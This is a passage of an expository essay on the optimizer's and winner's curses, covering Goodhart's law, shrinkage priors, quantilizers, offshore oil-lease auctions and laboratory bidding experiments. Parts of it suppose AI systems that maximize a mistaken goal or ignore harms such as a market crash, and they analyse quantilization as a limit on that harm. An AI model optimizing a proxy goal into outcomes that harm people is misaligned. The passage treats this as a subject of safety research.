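Suppose designers consider three measures of what people want, each running from 0 to 10. The correct one has a weight of 0.2 and the others have 0.4 each. A cautious plan scores 5 on all three, so its weighted average is 5. Another plan scores 0 on the correct measure and 10 and 8 on the others, for an average of 7.2. A system that maximizes the average takes the second plan, which is worthless by the correct measure. The weight of 0.2 does not reserve a fifth of the benefits for the correct measure, because it only sets how much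 gain on the other measures makes up for a loss on that one.

Demski estimated that the correct measure needs a weight above one half to guarantee that the plan with the highest weighted average scores above 0 on it. If scores run from 0 to 10, the correct measure has weight w, and some plan scores 10 on it, then the plan with the highest average scores at least 10 × (2w − 1)/w on it. A weight of 0.6 guarantees a score of 3.3. He regarded this as the worst case. Measures that designers find plausible tend to agree with one another, which makes it harder for a plan to score well on some and very badly on another.

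Armstrong replied that the calculation holds only if value rises roughly in proportion to resources. If the correct measure drops steeply whenever something essential disappears, the average drops too. In the example, if the second plan scores −30 instead of 0 on the correct measure, its average falls to 1.2 and the system chooses the cautious plan. He agreed that realizability is necessary, but said his project secures it by defining the desired goal as the output of a specified procedure and using a set of candidates large enough to include that output.

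In the same discussion, someone imagined a system that gives even odds to two goals, making paperclips and making staples. If one product is slightly cheaper to make, the system will do best on average by making only that one. A steep loss from having no staples would change its plan, but only if the designers knew about that loss and included it. Both sides accepted that such information reduces the problem, but they didn't settle whether it could remove the problem entirely.

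The same problem can affect the executive's posterior means, since they can also be wrong. For options A and B she computed 3 and 2, but the correct figures were 0.6 and 2. By choosing the option with the higher computed figure, she selected the larger error, just as someone who trusts raw estimates does. She could add a distribution over possible mistakes in her model, but that distribution could also be wrong. The errors may shrink at each step, as they did for the three options with a misjudged variance, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

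### Priors that nobody can justify

For many decisions, nobody has the data that would show whether a prior is right. Christopher Smith was responsible for GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses for most of his roughly two and a half years there. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), he accepts that Bayesian adjustment may work very well for an organization with many past estimates and precise measurements of how those projects turned out. Most charitable programs have no such records, and some causes are so new that nobody could have collected any.

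He borrows the term "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman for a solution that replaces a hard problem with a harder one, usually by assuming something that people do not have. In this case, people lack a prior. He argues that treating every outcome as equally likely does not supply one, because ignorance is not a probability distribution.

He also doubts the probabilities that go into the estimates. If someone asked several atheists how likely it is that an all-powerful god exists, he would expect answers such as 10%, 1% and 0.001%. The highest of these is 10,000 times the lowest, so multiplying each by the same enormous benefit gives results that differ by up to the same factor. When he estimates the chance that scientists will emulate a human brain in a computer within his lifetime, he thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. He suspects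 that when people make many such guesses, some causes will look promising only because of ignorance or error.

Karnofsky answered this kind of worry by relying on intuition, which he thought drew on more information than any formula could. Christopher Smith agrees that donors should take intuitions seriously, but he objects to calling the result a Bayesian adjustment because the name suggests a general mathematical method for critical thinking. He doesn't offer an alternative formula.

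His objection is a reason to doubt any single corrected number. It is a weaker reason to reject the correction itself, because a donor who refuses to state a prior and funds the highest raw estimate is acting as if her prior were flat. She can also learn a good deal without settling on a prior. If the executive keeps her prior variance of 1, option B is the better choice when A's noise variance exceeds 2. If she accepts that A's noise variance is 9, she should choose A only if true values have a variance above 15. She may be unable to say what either variance is and still be fairly sure whether it is above its threshold. If she cannot judge even that, she has learned that the choice depends on a variance she does not know.

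### Accurate models that promise false gains

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which the whole forecast gain is false, even though the model predicts well, the analyst collected the data by randomizing, and the analyst used separate samples to choose and to evaluate. Analysts often defend a forecast by citing these three conditions.

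Their example has a treatment that can take any value from 0 to 1, which we can picture as the dose of a drug. The benefit rises in a straight line to a peak at a dose t₀, then falls in a straight line to zero at a dose of 1. Researchers give randomly chosen doses to an unlimited number of patients, with no noise in the results, and fit a straight line through the origin. The slope of the best-fitting line is

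slope = peak benefit × (1 + t₀) / 2

The line always rises, so the model recommends a dose of 1. It predicts a benefit equal to the slope, but the real benefit at that dose is zero.

If the peak benefit is 100 at a dose of 0.99, the model predicts a benefit of 99.5. Its average squared error for the patients in the study is about 33, compared with a variance of 833 in their benefits, so it accounts for 96% of the variation. Moving the peak closer to a dose of 1 can make the fit arbitrarily accurate, and raising the peak can make the false prediction arbitrarily large.

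Separate samples help only if their errors are independent. Here, the error comes from assuming a straight line, so it is the same in both samples. Shrinking the slope towards a prior does not help either, since unlimited data would overwhelm any prior on the slope and leave the analyst certain of a benefit that does not exist.

Bastani and colleagues also describe the model as well calibrated because it is accurate overall. That is too generous if calibration has to hold at every level of the forecast. Among patients for whom the model predicts a benefit above 99, the true benefit averages only about 25. Checking those patients would reveal the problem, but they make up only half a percent of the study.

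Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that a sudden drop from the full benefit to none is unusual. They needed it because their example has only one variable. A simple model that uses many characteristics of each person can be wrong about many rare combinations of them, and the optimizer selects the combinations where the model overestimates the benefit.

A model flexible enough to contain the truth does not solve the problem, because analysts have to restrain flexible models to stop them from fitting noise. Bastani and colleagues show this with an example in which an agency can send refugees to city A or city B. Each refugee's outcome is b times a personal characteristic x in either city, so no assignment can improve the average outcome. In the past, the agency sent nearly everyone to B.

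The data therefore show clearly that outcomes in B follow b times x, but contain little information about A. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, splits the effect evenly between a part shared by both cities and a part specific to B, so it predicts b/2 times x in A. For a refugee with a negative x, this is better than the prediction for B, so the model recommends A. The predicted gain averages about 0.2b across all refugees, though the actual gain is zero. With enough data, the model's overall error becomes tiny and new samples give almost the same result, but the false gain remains.

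Ridge regression is a form of shrinkage, equivalent to a normal prior centered on zero for every coefficient. Under that prior, an effect specific to city B is as plausible as one common to both cities. If the two were equally common, the forecasts could be right on average over many such problems. But when city-specific effects are rare, the prior creates the optimizer's curse, which people expect shrinkage to remove.

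To see how large the effect might be in practice, Bastani and colleagues simulated refugee placement across 43 locations, using refugee characteristics and placement rates from a published US study. They generated employment so that no assignment policy could raise it. The usual evaluation method still estimated gains of around 60%, within the 22–75% range reported in published studies of real placements. The method could therefore have produced the published gains even if the real gains were zero, though the simulation does not show that the published gains were false. One of the groups that published those studies has since made new estimates that do not depend on a model's predictions.

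The practice is common. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that fitted a model to data, optimized a decision with it and reported the improvement. In 53 of them, the researchers evaluated the result with a model, and in 35 they used the same model that had produced the decision.

A safer evaluation uses only cases in which the old, randomized decision matched the new policy, and weights each one by one divided by the probability of that old decision. If a refugee had a 1 in 43 chance of being sent to the recommended city and was sent there, that refugee's outcome counts 43 times. The estimate is unbiased if the policy was chosen on other data, whatever the true relationship looks like, but it can be very imprecise because so few cases match.

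### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The dose example is a case of extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves into a region where the proxy and the goal no longer have their usual relationship. It is not regressional Goodhart, another of the four forms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish, because the study had no noise.

This can happen because a simple model fits ordinary cases well but fails elsewhere, as the straight line did, or because the relationship itself changes. For example, an instrument that measures wind speed may read too low once the wind exceeds what it was designed for, so readings near the limit understate the damage to expect. Shrinkage can correct for this only if the analyst's error model allows for such a change. An engineer who knows the instrument's limit can build it into the model, but could not learn of it from a normal error model fitted to ordinary days.

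*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* suggests instead looking for signs of a change and checking results externally before optimizing further, especially when moving quickly. It treats extremal failures as mistakes of overoptimization, which similar methods might address. For the dose, that would mean trying 0.9 and then 0.95 on new patients instead of going straight to 1.

In causal Goodhart, the decision maker's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who builds windmills where the wind is strongest. Enough windmills in one area will slow the wind there, so even a perfect measurement taken beforehand would overstate its speed. The same thing happens when a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two different tests may have moved together because both reflected those skills, and once everyone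 has them, a score on one test is a worse predictor of the score on the other. In the simplest case, the teacher alters the grades, which raises the measure without improving learning.

Shrinkage does not correct this form, because it adjusts for errors that were present when someone made the estimate. The analyst has to model what the action will do. David Manheim, commenting on Demski's post, thought that combining several measures could still help. An action that improves the real cause should raise most of the measures, while one that works on a side effect may raise only one. Better teaching, for example, is likely to improve test scores, homework and attendance together. Combining measures helps in this way only if at least some of them are hard to raise by other means.

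Adversarial Goodhart arises when other people have their own goals and respond to the measure. In a well-known but possibly untrue story, the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. People can also respond just by selecting which options to show. Suppose a broker shows a client only investments for which both the forecast error and the broker's commission are high. The client picks the highest forecast, which tends to have the largest error, and the broker earns a large commission. A prior that describes all investments is wrong for the ones she sees.

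Shrinkage can even encourage this behavior. The speculative project, with an estimate of 3, lost to a well-studied one because the noise variance of its estimate was 4. If its staff know how the executive corrects estimates, they can claim a noise variance of 0.5. This raises the project's posterior mean from 0.6 to 2.0, and they win the money.

Demski argues for randomizing when facing an adversary. Suppose a supplier can pad one of two invoices and an auditor has time to check only one. If the auditor always checks the larger invoice, the supplier will pad the smaller. If the auditor tosses a coin, the supplier gets caught half the time, whichever invoice he pads. A Bayesian can work this out with game theory, so Demski does not think it refutes Bayesian reasoning. But randomizing goes beyond moving estimates toward a prior mean.

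### Choosing at random from the top

Randomizing among good options also offers some protection against unforeseen errors. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule for doing this in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her motivating example, a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

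Her rule, the quantilizer, needs a trusted distribution of actions, such as the plans experienced managers would propose. It draws one at random from the top fraction q by estimated value, keeping the relative probabilities of the trusted distribution. With 1,000 equally likely plans and a q of 1%, it picks one of the ten with the highest estimates. With a q of 100% it imitates the managers, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximizer.

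Let T(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and S(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions outside the top fraction have S(a) = 0. The actions inside it have a total probability of q under T, so the quantilizer has to divide their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. For every action, therefore,

S(a) ≤ T(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does and that the estimate leaves out. It can be any number that is not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

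expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the trusted distribution

The limit on expected harm holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or which actions cause it. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the managers' plans would lose the firm $100 million in a way that the estimates do not show. The expected harm from following a manager is $10,000. For a quantilizer with a q of 1%, it is at most $1 million, and it is that high only if the disastrous plan is among the top hundred in 10,000. The quantilizer then picks that plan one time in a hundred, while a maximizer picks it every time if it has the highest estimate.

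The cap on S(a) is also necessary for the bound. If a rule gave some action more probability than T(a)/q, all the harm might come from that action, and the expected harm would then exceed the bound. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey (2019) explains Taylor's further result that the quantilizer achieves the highest estimated value of any rule that respects the cap. It gives the actions with the highest estimates as much probability as the cap allows.

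This cap is much stricter than a limit on KL divergence. A quantilizer with a q of 1% can make extreme outputs at most 100 times more likely, while the KL limit in the earlier example allowed a model to make them about 4.7 million times more likely.

Best-of-n is a simpler procedure with a similar guarantee. It draws n actions from the trusted distribution and keeps the one with the highest estimate. The chance that a particular action appears among the n draws is at most n × T(a), so the expected harm is at most n times that of the trusted distribution. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer itself as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

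### What the guarantee assumes

The bound helps only if the trusted distribution is fairly safe and useful actions are common enough in it. If 1% of the managers' plans are harmful and those plans have the highest estimates, a quantilizer with a q of 1% will choose a harmful plan every time without breaking the bound. If no manager would propose a plan that solves the problem, no value of q will produce one.

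The errors must also be harms that the estimate misses. Carey points out that the quantilizer gives the best guarantee when the true value can fall below the estimate but not exceed it. Ordinary actions may have large good and bad effects that roughly cancel out, as when a small delay changes who meets whom for years afterward. The expected harm of the trusted distribution, counted without the benefits, is then already huge, and multiplying it by 1/q gives a bound too large to rule anything out. The quantilizer may also keep the harms of ordinary behavior but lose the benefits that balanced them.

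Repeated choices weaken the bound if the harm depends on their combination. Suppose a trading program makes 20 decisions to buy or sell, its trusted distribution gives each action an even chance, and it uses a q of one half each time. It will always take the action with the higher estimate, so it may follow one sequence with certainty. The trusted distribution would produce that sequence about once in a million attempts. If the harm from each trade adds up, the expected total is at most double what it would be under the trusted distribution. If only that sequence is harmful, perhaps because it triggers other traders' programs, the expected harm can be about a million times larger.

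The program could instead rank whole sequences of decisions and draw from the top fraction, but this lowers the value it obtains. Suppose it makes two decisions, and in each it names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. All numbers are equally likely under the trusted distribution. Drawing from the top eighth of each decision separately earns 1.88 on average, and harm that depends on the pair can be 64 times larger than under the trusted distribution. Drawing from the top eighth of pairs earns 1.67 on average and limits that harm to 8 times its level under the trusted distribution.

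### Would a better prior do as well?

The executive with 10,000 options illustrates both the downside of a quantilizer and the losses it can prevent. She still halves every estimate, so the rules below differ only in which option she chooses.

| Rule for choosing among 10,000 options | Average true value if every noise variance is 1 | Average true value if 1% of options have a noise variance of 9 |
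|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Random choice from the top 0.1% | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If her error model is right, she loses more value the further she moves from the highest estimate. Choosing at random from the top 1% then loses almost a third of the value, but if the model is wrong, it more than doubles the value of her choice. Choosing from the top 10% protects her almost completely against a wrong model, but if the model is right, it yields less than half the value of choosing the highest estimate.

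A Bayesian can reply that she should repair the model instead. If she knew that 1% of options are very noisy, but not which ones, she would compute the correct posterior means and choose an option with an estimate near 4.4. That option would be worth 1.9 on average, more than under any of the random rules. She would lose nothing when every variance is 1, provided she knew that too. With correct beliefs, choosing the highest posterior mean is always at least as good as randomizing. A quantilizer also requires someone to decide which distribution to trust and how small q should be, and the best q in the table depends on how many options are noisy, which she did not know.

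The reply is correct about the ideal but assumes that she can write down the better prior. The quantilizer instead requires a source of actions whose average harm she is willing to multiply by 1/q. A hospital may have good evidence that its doctors' ordinary prescriptions rarely cause disasters but no idea how its new dosing model might fail, which gives it a reason to stay near ordinary practice. A firm that knows its forecasts are noisy, but has hundreds of past forecasts and results to compare, is better off estimating the noise and taking the option with the highest posterior mean.

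Demski finds it appealing that a quantilizer can safely optimize harder as its designers become more certain of the goal. He takes this as a hint that uncertainty about a goal justifies only a limited amount of optimization, however carefully someone represents that uncertainty, though he says this intuition may be wrong. The bound does not establish the intuition, because it compares the quantilizer only with rules that must guard against every possible harm. Someone who can rule out most of those harms doesn't need to give up so much value.

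## Evidence from oil-lease auctions and laboratory bidding

An executive ranking her own projects sees every estimate, but a bidder in a sealed-bid auction sees only her own, and her rivals' estimates help decide whether she wins. Economists have looked for losses from winning with too high an estimate in the records of offshore oil leases and in laboratory auctions for real money.

### One prize and many estimates

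In a common-value auction, the prize is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows its value when bidding. An oil tract is the usual example, because it holds the same oil whoever drills it. Most real auctions combine a common value with a private value that differs between bidders. Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, give the example of buyers who want a painting partly for their own pleasure and partly to resell it.

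In the laboratory auctions that Kagel and Levin ran, each bidder received a private estimate that was equally likely to fall anywhere within a distance ε of the true value. With N bidders, the estimates divide this range into N + 1 parts, which are equally long on average. The range is 2ε long, so the highest estimate lies on average 2ε/(N + 1) below the top. It therefore exceeds the true value by an average of

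ε − 2ε/(N + 1) = ε(N − 1)/(N + 1)

On average, the highest estimate exceeds the prize's value by 0.6ε with four bidders and 0.75ε with seven. If the prize is worth $100 and ε is $30, the highest of four estimates averages $118 and the highest of seven averages $122.50, even though each estimate is unbiased.

### Why shrinking one's own estimate is not enough

A bidder in these auctions could not solve the problem by moving her estimate towards a correct prior. The experimenters drew the true value from a wide range in which all values were equally likely, so her posterior mean equals her estimate unless the estimate is near one end of the range. Even though she has applied Bayes' rule correctly to what she knows, she overestimates by $18 on average when she has the highest of four estimates.

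The same problem remains with a prior that does shrink estimates. Suppose the prize's value is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and each of four bidders has an estimate with an independent normal error of variance 1. Given this prior, each bidder halves her estimate. The highest estimate exceeds the true value by 1.03 on average, so the winner's halved estimate averages 0.51. The prize's value still averages 0, because it is worth the same whoever wins it.

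An executive choosing among four projects with the same prior and the same noise would, on average, forecast 0.73 for her choice and get 0.73. Her estimates differ partly because the projects differ, so a high estimate is some evidence of a better project. The four bidders are all estimating the same prize, so their estimates differ only because of error.

The bidder's halved estimate is right on average over all the auctions she enters, but too high on average in the ones she wins. She needs to condition on winning by working out the prize's average value when her estimate is the highest. In the laboratory auctions, she would subtract 0.6ε or 0.75ε from her estimate. The proof that a correct Bayesian estimate does not disappoint then applies to her, because her evidence now includes the fact that she won. If she could see all four estimates in the normal example, she would divide their sum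 by five, and winning would give her no further information.

### Losing money and earning less than expected

In Thaler's two versions of the winner's curse, the winner either loses money or earns less than expected. When bidders bid somewhat below their estimates, the winner can earn less than expected without losing money. Suppose the prize is worth $100, ε is $30, and all bidders follow the same rule.

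| What each bidder offers | Profit implied by the winner's own estimate | Average profit with four bidders | Average profit with seven bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her estimate | $0 | −$18.00 | −$22.50 |
| $20 less than her estimate | $20 | $2.00 | −$2.50 |
| $30 less than her estimate | $30 | $12.00 | $7.50 |

Bidders who bid $20 below their estimates make money on average in groups of four, but only a tenth of the $20 profit that the winner's estimate implied. In groups of seven, they lose money on average with the same rule. Bidders who bid $30 below their estimates never lose money, because no estimate is more than $30 above the prize's value. A winner who follows this rule will be disappointed only if she expected to earn the full $30.

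Bidding about ε below one's estimate is also close to the equilibrium that Kagel and Levin calculate, where no bidder gains by changing only her own bid. With four bidders, 60% of the reduction corrects for the winner's expected overestimate, and the rest is expected profit. With seven, the correction takes up 75%. A bidder facing more rivals has reason to bid higher because she is less likely to win, but she also has to allow for a larger overestimate if she wins.

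Subtracting a fixed percentage from each estimate works no better than subtracting a fixed sum. In AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Kagel imagines oil companies that all bid 30% below their estimates. The company with the highest estimate still wins, and it overpays if that estimate is more than about 43% above the lease's true value.

Many theorists use "winner's curse" to mean the gap between what the prize seems worth before and after a bidder allows for what winning implies. Even a perfectly rational bidder faces that gap. In Thaler's two senses, however, nobody is cursed if all the bidders are rational, a point he takes from Cox and Isaac. The argument is sound, since rational bidders lower their bids by the right amount and have correct expectations of profit, but it does not show whether oil companies and students bid this way.

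### Returns on offshore oil leases

The US government has auctioned offshore oil and gas leases since 1954. Companies may survey a tract with sound waves before a sale but may not drill. According to *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse* (Hendricks, Porter and Tan, 2003), several companies usually share the cost of one survey, roughly $12 million, but interpret the same data quite differently. Only 39% of the tracts that received bids between 1954 and 1979 turned out to be productive.

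Capen, Clapp and Campbell studied bidding because their employer, Atlantic Richfield, had once won everything it bid on in a sale, which left it short of money for a couple of years. Their 1971 article claimed that, since 1950, Gulf of Mexico leases had returned less than a local credit union would have paid. They also reported that in Alaska's 1969 North Slope sale, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. On 77% of the tracts, the winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up.

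The Alaska figures show that companies disagreed widely about what the tracts were worth, which is when a winner's curse can be large, but not that the winners overbid or lost money. Bidders in a sealed-bid auction can't see each other's bids, so a large gap between the top two is normal. Gulf of Mexico winners, who made money overall on one set of assumptions, also bid about twice as much as the runner-up on average.

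The article's claim about low returns also came from employees of a company that would benefit if its rivals bid less. Kagel and Levin mention that talk of a curse may have served to coordinate lower bids, but they offer no evidence that it did.

Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen later calculated the returns on 1,223 Gulf leases sold between 1954 and 1969. Thaler reports that 62% of them were dry, another 16% produced something but lost money, and 22% were profitable. At a discount rate of 12.5%, the average lease lost $192,128, even though the oil price rose from $3 to $35 a barrel between 1970 and 1981, which no bidder could have foreseen. Thaler considers the results consistent at least with companies earning less than they expected.

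Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987), in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, examined 1,200 Gulf leases from the same years and found an average profit of $1.63 million per lease in 1972 dollars. (OCS stands for Outer Continental Shelf, the federal seabed off the coast.) They assumed that real oil prices had stayed constant, as bidders at the time would have expected, and discounted future income at 5%.

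The choice of discount rate matters because oil revenue arrives years after a company pays its bid. A million dollars received ten years after the sale counts as about $310,000 at 12.5% but about $610,000 at 5%. The two rates are not strictly comparable, since Mead and colleagues did not adjust prices for inflation, while the later study did. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau also left out the cost of surveys and other overheads, which makes the companies' profits look higher than they were. Neither calculation measures what the companies expected to earn, so neither can show whether they were disappointed.

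### Did the companies allow for winning?

Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau measured the effect of selection more directly by calculating what the companies would have earned if they had won every tract they bid on, at the price they bid. The average would have been $3.76 million per tract, more than twice the $1.63 million they earned on the tracts they did win. A common-value auction should produce this gap, because a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued. The companies still bid low enough to make a profit, so the gap doesn't mean that they were naive.

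The researchers then worked out how much profit each of 18 companies or groups of companies would have made if it had multiplied all its bids by the same factor and its rivals' bids had stayed the same. For 12 of the 18, the most profitable factor was below 1, so they would have gained by bidding less. Thaler puts the median factor at 0.68, although the factors printed in the study seem to have a median of about 0.80. Shell's best factor, 0.85, would have raised its profit only from $533 million to $557 million. Standard Oil of California could have raised its profit from $196 million to $358 million by cutting its bids by 70%. Texaco, which lost $374 million, had a best factor of 0.15 and would have lost money even if it had won every tract it bid on.

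These factors are hard to interpret because they were chosen in hindsight. The researchers tried about forty for each company and picked the one with the highest profit. Profits are noisy, so the highest of forty exaggerates what the company could have gained by following a better rule. In some cases the best factor depended on one or two tracts. Five companies had best factors above 1, and one had a factor of exactly 1. If each of the other 17 factors had been equally likely to fall above or below 1, there would be about a 7% chance of at least 12 falling below. That calculation assumes the companies' luck was independent, which isn't true of companies bidding in the same sales. The evidence is suggestive for the whole group and more convincing for Texaco, which lost an average of $8.5 million per tract won.

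Profits on tracts in unexplored areas also fell as the number of bidders rose, and became negative with seven or more. Companies that ignored the effect of extra rivals would produce this pattern, but companies that allowed for the right number of rivals on average would produce a similar one, because they don't know how many will bid on a particular tract. In the example with ε equal to $30, a company that always allows for four bidders overestimates the prize by $4.50 when it wins against six rivals, and underestimates it by $8 when it wins against one. Its forecasts could be right overall, but an economist who looked only at the crowded auctions would still find a curse.

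Other tests favour the view that companies allowed for the winner's curse. Average losses on crowded tracts would be smaller if companies lowered their bids when they expected more competition. *Uncertainty, Experience and the "Winner's Curse" in OCS Lease Bidding* found that individual firms did bid less on tracts with more bidders in a region where values were very uncertain, but not in a sale where companies had bid before and already owned related tracts. The study corrected for companies' decisions not to bid, which had hidden the effect in earlier work.

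*Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) provides the most thorough contrary evidence, using leases in unexplored areas sold from 1954 to 1970. Its main test is whether a company could have gained by changing its bid slightly. Suppose a company bids $10 million and has an even chance of winning, and bidding $1 million more would raise that chance by five percentage points. The increase would cost $0.5 million on average, since the company pays only if it wins. To justify that cost, the additional wins must yield about $10 million each in profit, so the tracts won only because of the higher bid must be worth about $20 million each. The researchers could compare such implied values with the tracts' actual values.

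On tracts with more than six potential bidders, the bids fitted the equilibrium prediction. On less competitive tracts, companies bid too much because they overestimated what the tracts were worth. The data rejected a model in which companies ignore the information from winning. That mistake should have caused the most overbidding where there were many rivals, so the pattern looks more like poor valuation.

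This need not contradict the earlier losses on tracts with seven or more bids. The 2003 study counted the companies interested in an area, which rivals could largely observe before the sale, while the earlier figures counted the bids submitted, which nobody knew in advance. The 2003 test assumes that the researchers' estimates of each tract's value are sound. It also describes average behaviour, so one company could still have overbid for years. *The Role of Information in U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Lease Auctions* (1995) likewise argues that equilibrium models accurately predict the outcomes of the lease sales.

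The effect of conditioning on winning is easiest to see when one bidder knows more than the others, as when a company bids on a lease next to a tract it owns where oil has already been found. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found that these neighbours earned high profits on such leases, while the other companies roughly broke even on average. The other companies lost money on the tracts they won when only one or two companies bid. An outsider that wins at a low price has often won because the neighbour didn't want the tract.

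Fear of the curse can also prevent a worthwhile sale. Several companies may each have a mildly encouraging survey, and each may stay out because winning would mean that the others valued the tract less. Pooling their information would solve this, and until late 1975 the law allowed all companies to bid jointly. Yet joint bids made up only 18.6% of the bids submitted by the twelve largest bidders from 1954 to 1970. Hendricks, Porter and Tan explain that a company with a very good survey may prefer to bid alone rather than share the profit with partners whose surveys are worse. They found that companies rarely bid jointly on tracts with fewer than five potential bidders, which were generally riskier.

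### Jars of coins

In laboratory experiments, the experimenter knows what the prize is worth. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, had 419 MBA students at Boston University bid for jars of pennies, nickels or paper clips with an assigned value. Unknown to the students, each jar was worth $8. The students also estimated each jar's value, with a $2 prize for the closest estimate, and gave a range they were 90% sure contained it.

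The students tended to undervalue the jars, with an average estimate of $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, a loss of $2.01 to the winner. The typical student bid only around $3.70, according to the researchers' fitted equation. Bids rose with estimates, which the selection effect depends on. A student's uncertainty had little effect on the bid, since widening the 90% range by a dollar lowered it by only three cents, and the number of rivals had no effect.

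The $10.01 needs careful interpretation because of how Bazerman and Samuelson calculated it. They told every student in a class how many people would be in her group, from 4 to 26, and then averaged the winning bid over every group of that size the class could have formed. In a class of 40 with groups of ten, the highest bidder appears in a quarter of the possible groups and wins in all of them, so one reckless bid has a large effect. Bazerman and Samuelson warn that a handful of grossly inflated bids influenced the averages. The winning bid averaged less than $8 in 22 of the 48 auctions.

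They also found that winning bids rose by $3.61 for each extra dollar in the average width of the students' ranges, and by 18 cents for each extra bidder. The first figure rests on only four kinds of jar, whose average widths ran from $5.20 to $6.58, so something else about the jars might explain it. The students received no feedback until they had finished, so the experiment shows how people bid the first few times but can't show whether they would learn from losing money.

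### Buying a company from someone who knows its value

Samuelson and Bazerman devised a second experiment that tests conditioning without rival bidders. The student represents a company that may buy another company. The target's value under its present owners is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 a share, and it will be worth 50% more to the buyer. The owners know the true value and accept any offer at least that high. The student must decide how much to offer.

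Most people reason that the company is worth $50 on average to its owners and $75 to the buyer, so an offer between these figures should make a profit. But the owners accept an offer of $60 only if the company is worth $60 or less to them. Its average value in those cases is $30, which makes it worth $45 to the buyer, who loses $15. For any offer B up to $100, the average value when the owners accept is

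1.5 × B/2 = 0.75B

On average, the buyer loses a quarter of any accepted offer, so the best choice is to offer nothing, much as the executive should decline a project from a group that usually loses money. Thaler reports that over 90% of the students made a positive offer, and most offered between $50 and $75. Paying some of them according to their results lowered the offers only a little.

Weiner, Bazerman and Carroll then gave the problem to 69 MBA students at Northwestern University 20 times, paying them according to their results and telling them after each round what the company had been worth. Only five learned to offer a dollar or less, starting in the eighth round on average. The others showed no sign of learning, and their average offer rose slightly in the last few rounds.

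The feedback may have been less instructive than it sounds. A student who offers $60 every time can expect the owners to refuse eight times in 20. About four of the 12 accepted offers will make a profit, because in those rounds the company is worth more than $40 to its owners, and the other eight will lose money. The average loss is $9 a round, but results range from a gain of $30 to a loss of $60, so a student could easily blame the losses on bad luck. Showing students the average result of hundreds of rounds would teach the lesson better.

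Because the best offer is zero, the experiment can't show how people behave when trade is worthwhile but calls for a smaller offer. The buyer knows the exact odds, so noise doesn't inflate her estimate. Her mistake is failing to ask what an acceptance implies, a question a bidder also needs to ask about winning an auction.

### Small and large groups

Kagel and Levin's auctions gave people more opportunity to learn. The experimenters told each bidder ε and the highest and lowest possible values of the prize given her estimate. After every auction, they showed everyone the true value, all the bids and the estimates behind them. Bidders started with some cash, and anyone whose balance fell below zero had to stop.

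In the first nine auctions, inexperienced bidders lost $2.57 on average, and the winner made a profit in only 17% of the auctions. Overbidding was widespread, with 82% of winning bids and 59% of all bids exceeding what the prize was worth on average to a bidder with the highest estimate. Two in five participants went bankrupt.

Bidders who had already taken part in at least one such experiment did better, but they made a profit only in small groups.

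| Bidders | Average profit per auction | Profit predicted by the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced, first nine auctions | −$2.57 | $1.90 |
| Some experience, groups of 3–4 | $4.32 | $7.48 |
| Some experience, groups of 6–7 | −$0.54 | $4.82 |

(Thaler gives slightly different figures for the large groups, a loss of $0.88 against a predicted profit of $4.68.) In the small groups, winners made money, but only 58% of what equilibrium bidding would have earned them. In the large groups, they lost money because people raised their bids when they had more rivals, instead of lowering them. Bidders seem to have learned how much to take off their estimates in a small group without learning why. The experiments recorded bids but not bidders' forecasts, so "less than expected" means less than the theory predicts, and some bidders in small groups may have been satisfied with their profits.

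Kagel and Levin found further evidence by announcing the lowest estimate to everyone before the bidding. In equilibrium, this news reduces uncertainty, so bidders bid higher and the seller earns more. In small groups, the seller's revenue rose by 38% of the predicted amount. In large groups, it fell by $1.79 an auction instead of rising by the predicted $1.78. It fell because some bidders had been too optimistic, an error that equilibrium bidders would not make, and they cut their bids when they learned that someone else had a much lower estimate.

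### Other explanations for the losses

Hansen and Lott suggested that overbidding could be rational, because a bidder with little cash left can lose only that cash but keeps any profit. Kagel and Levin answered with simulations in which bidders' estimates could be off by up to $30 and each bidder had $4.50. Even then, bidding above the equilibrium didn't raise a bidder's expected profit, and 48 of the 50 bidders in their experiments always had at least $4.50. Hansen and Lott's explanation also predicts more overbidding in small groups, where a high bid is more likely to win, but the experiments found more in large groups.

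Lind and Plott removed most of the risk of bankruptcy in another way, by running other auctions at the same time in which participants were sure to make money. Anyone who still finished in debt had to work off the debt by photocopying and running errands. The results were much the same. In a different experiment, Holt and Sherman ruled out the possibility that people overbid because they enjoy winning.

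Lind and Plott also noticed that bids were closer to equilibrium bids than to the bids of people who ignore what winning implies about their estimates. Kagel and Levin think bidders probably make part of the necessary correction. The bidders in the earlier example did this by taking $20 off their estimates, but they still lost money in groups of seven.

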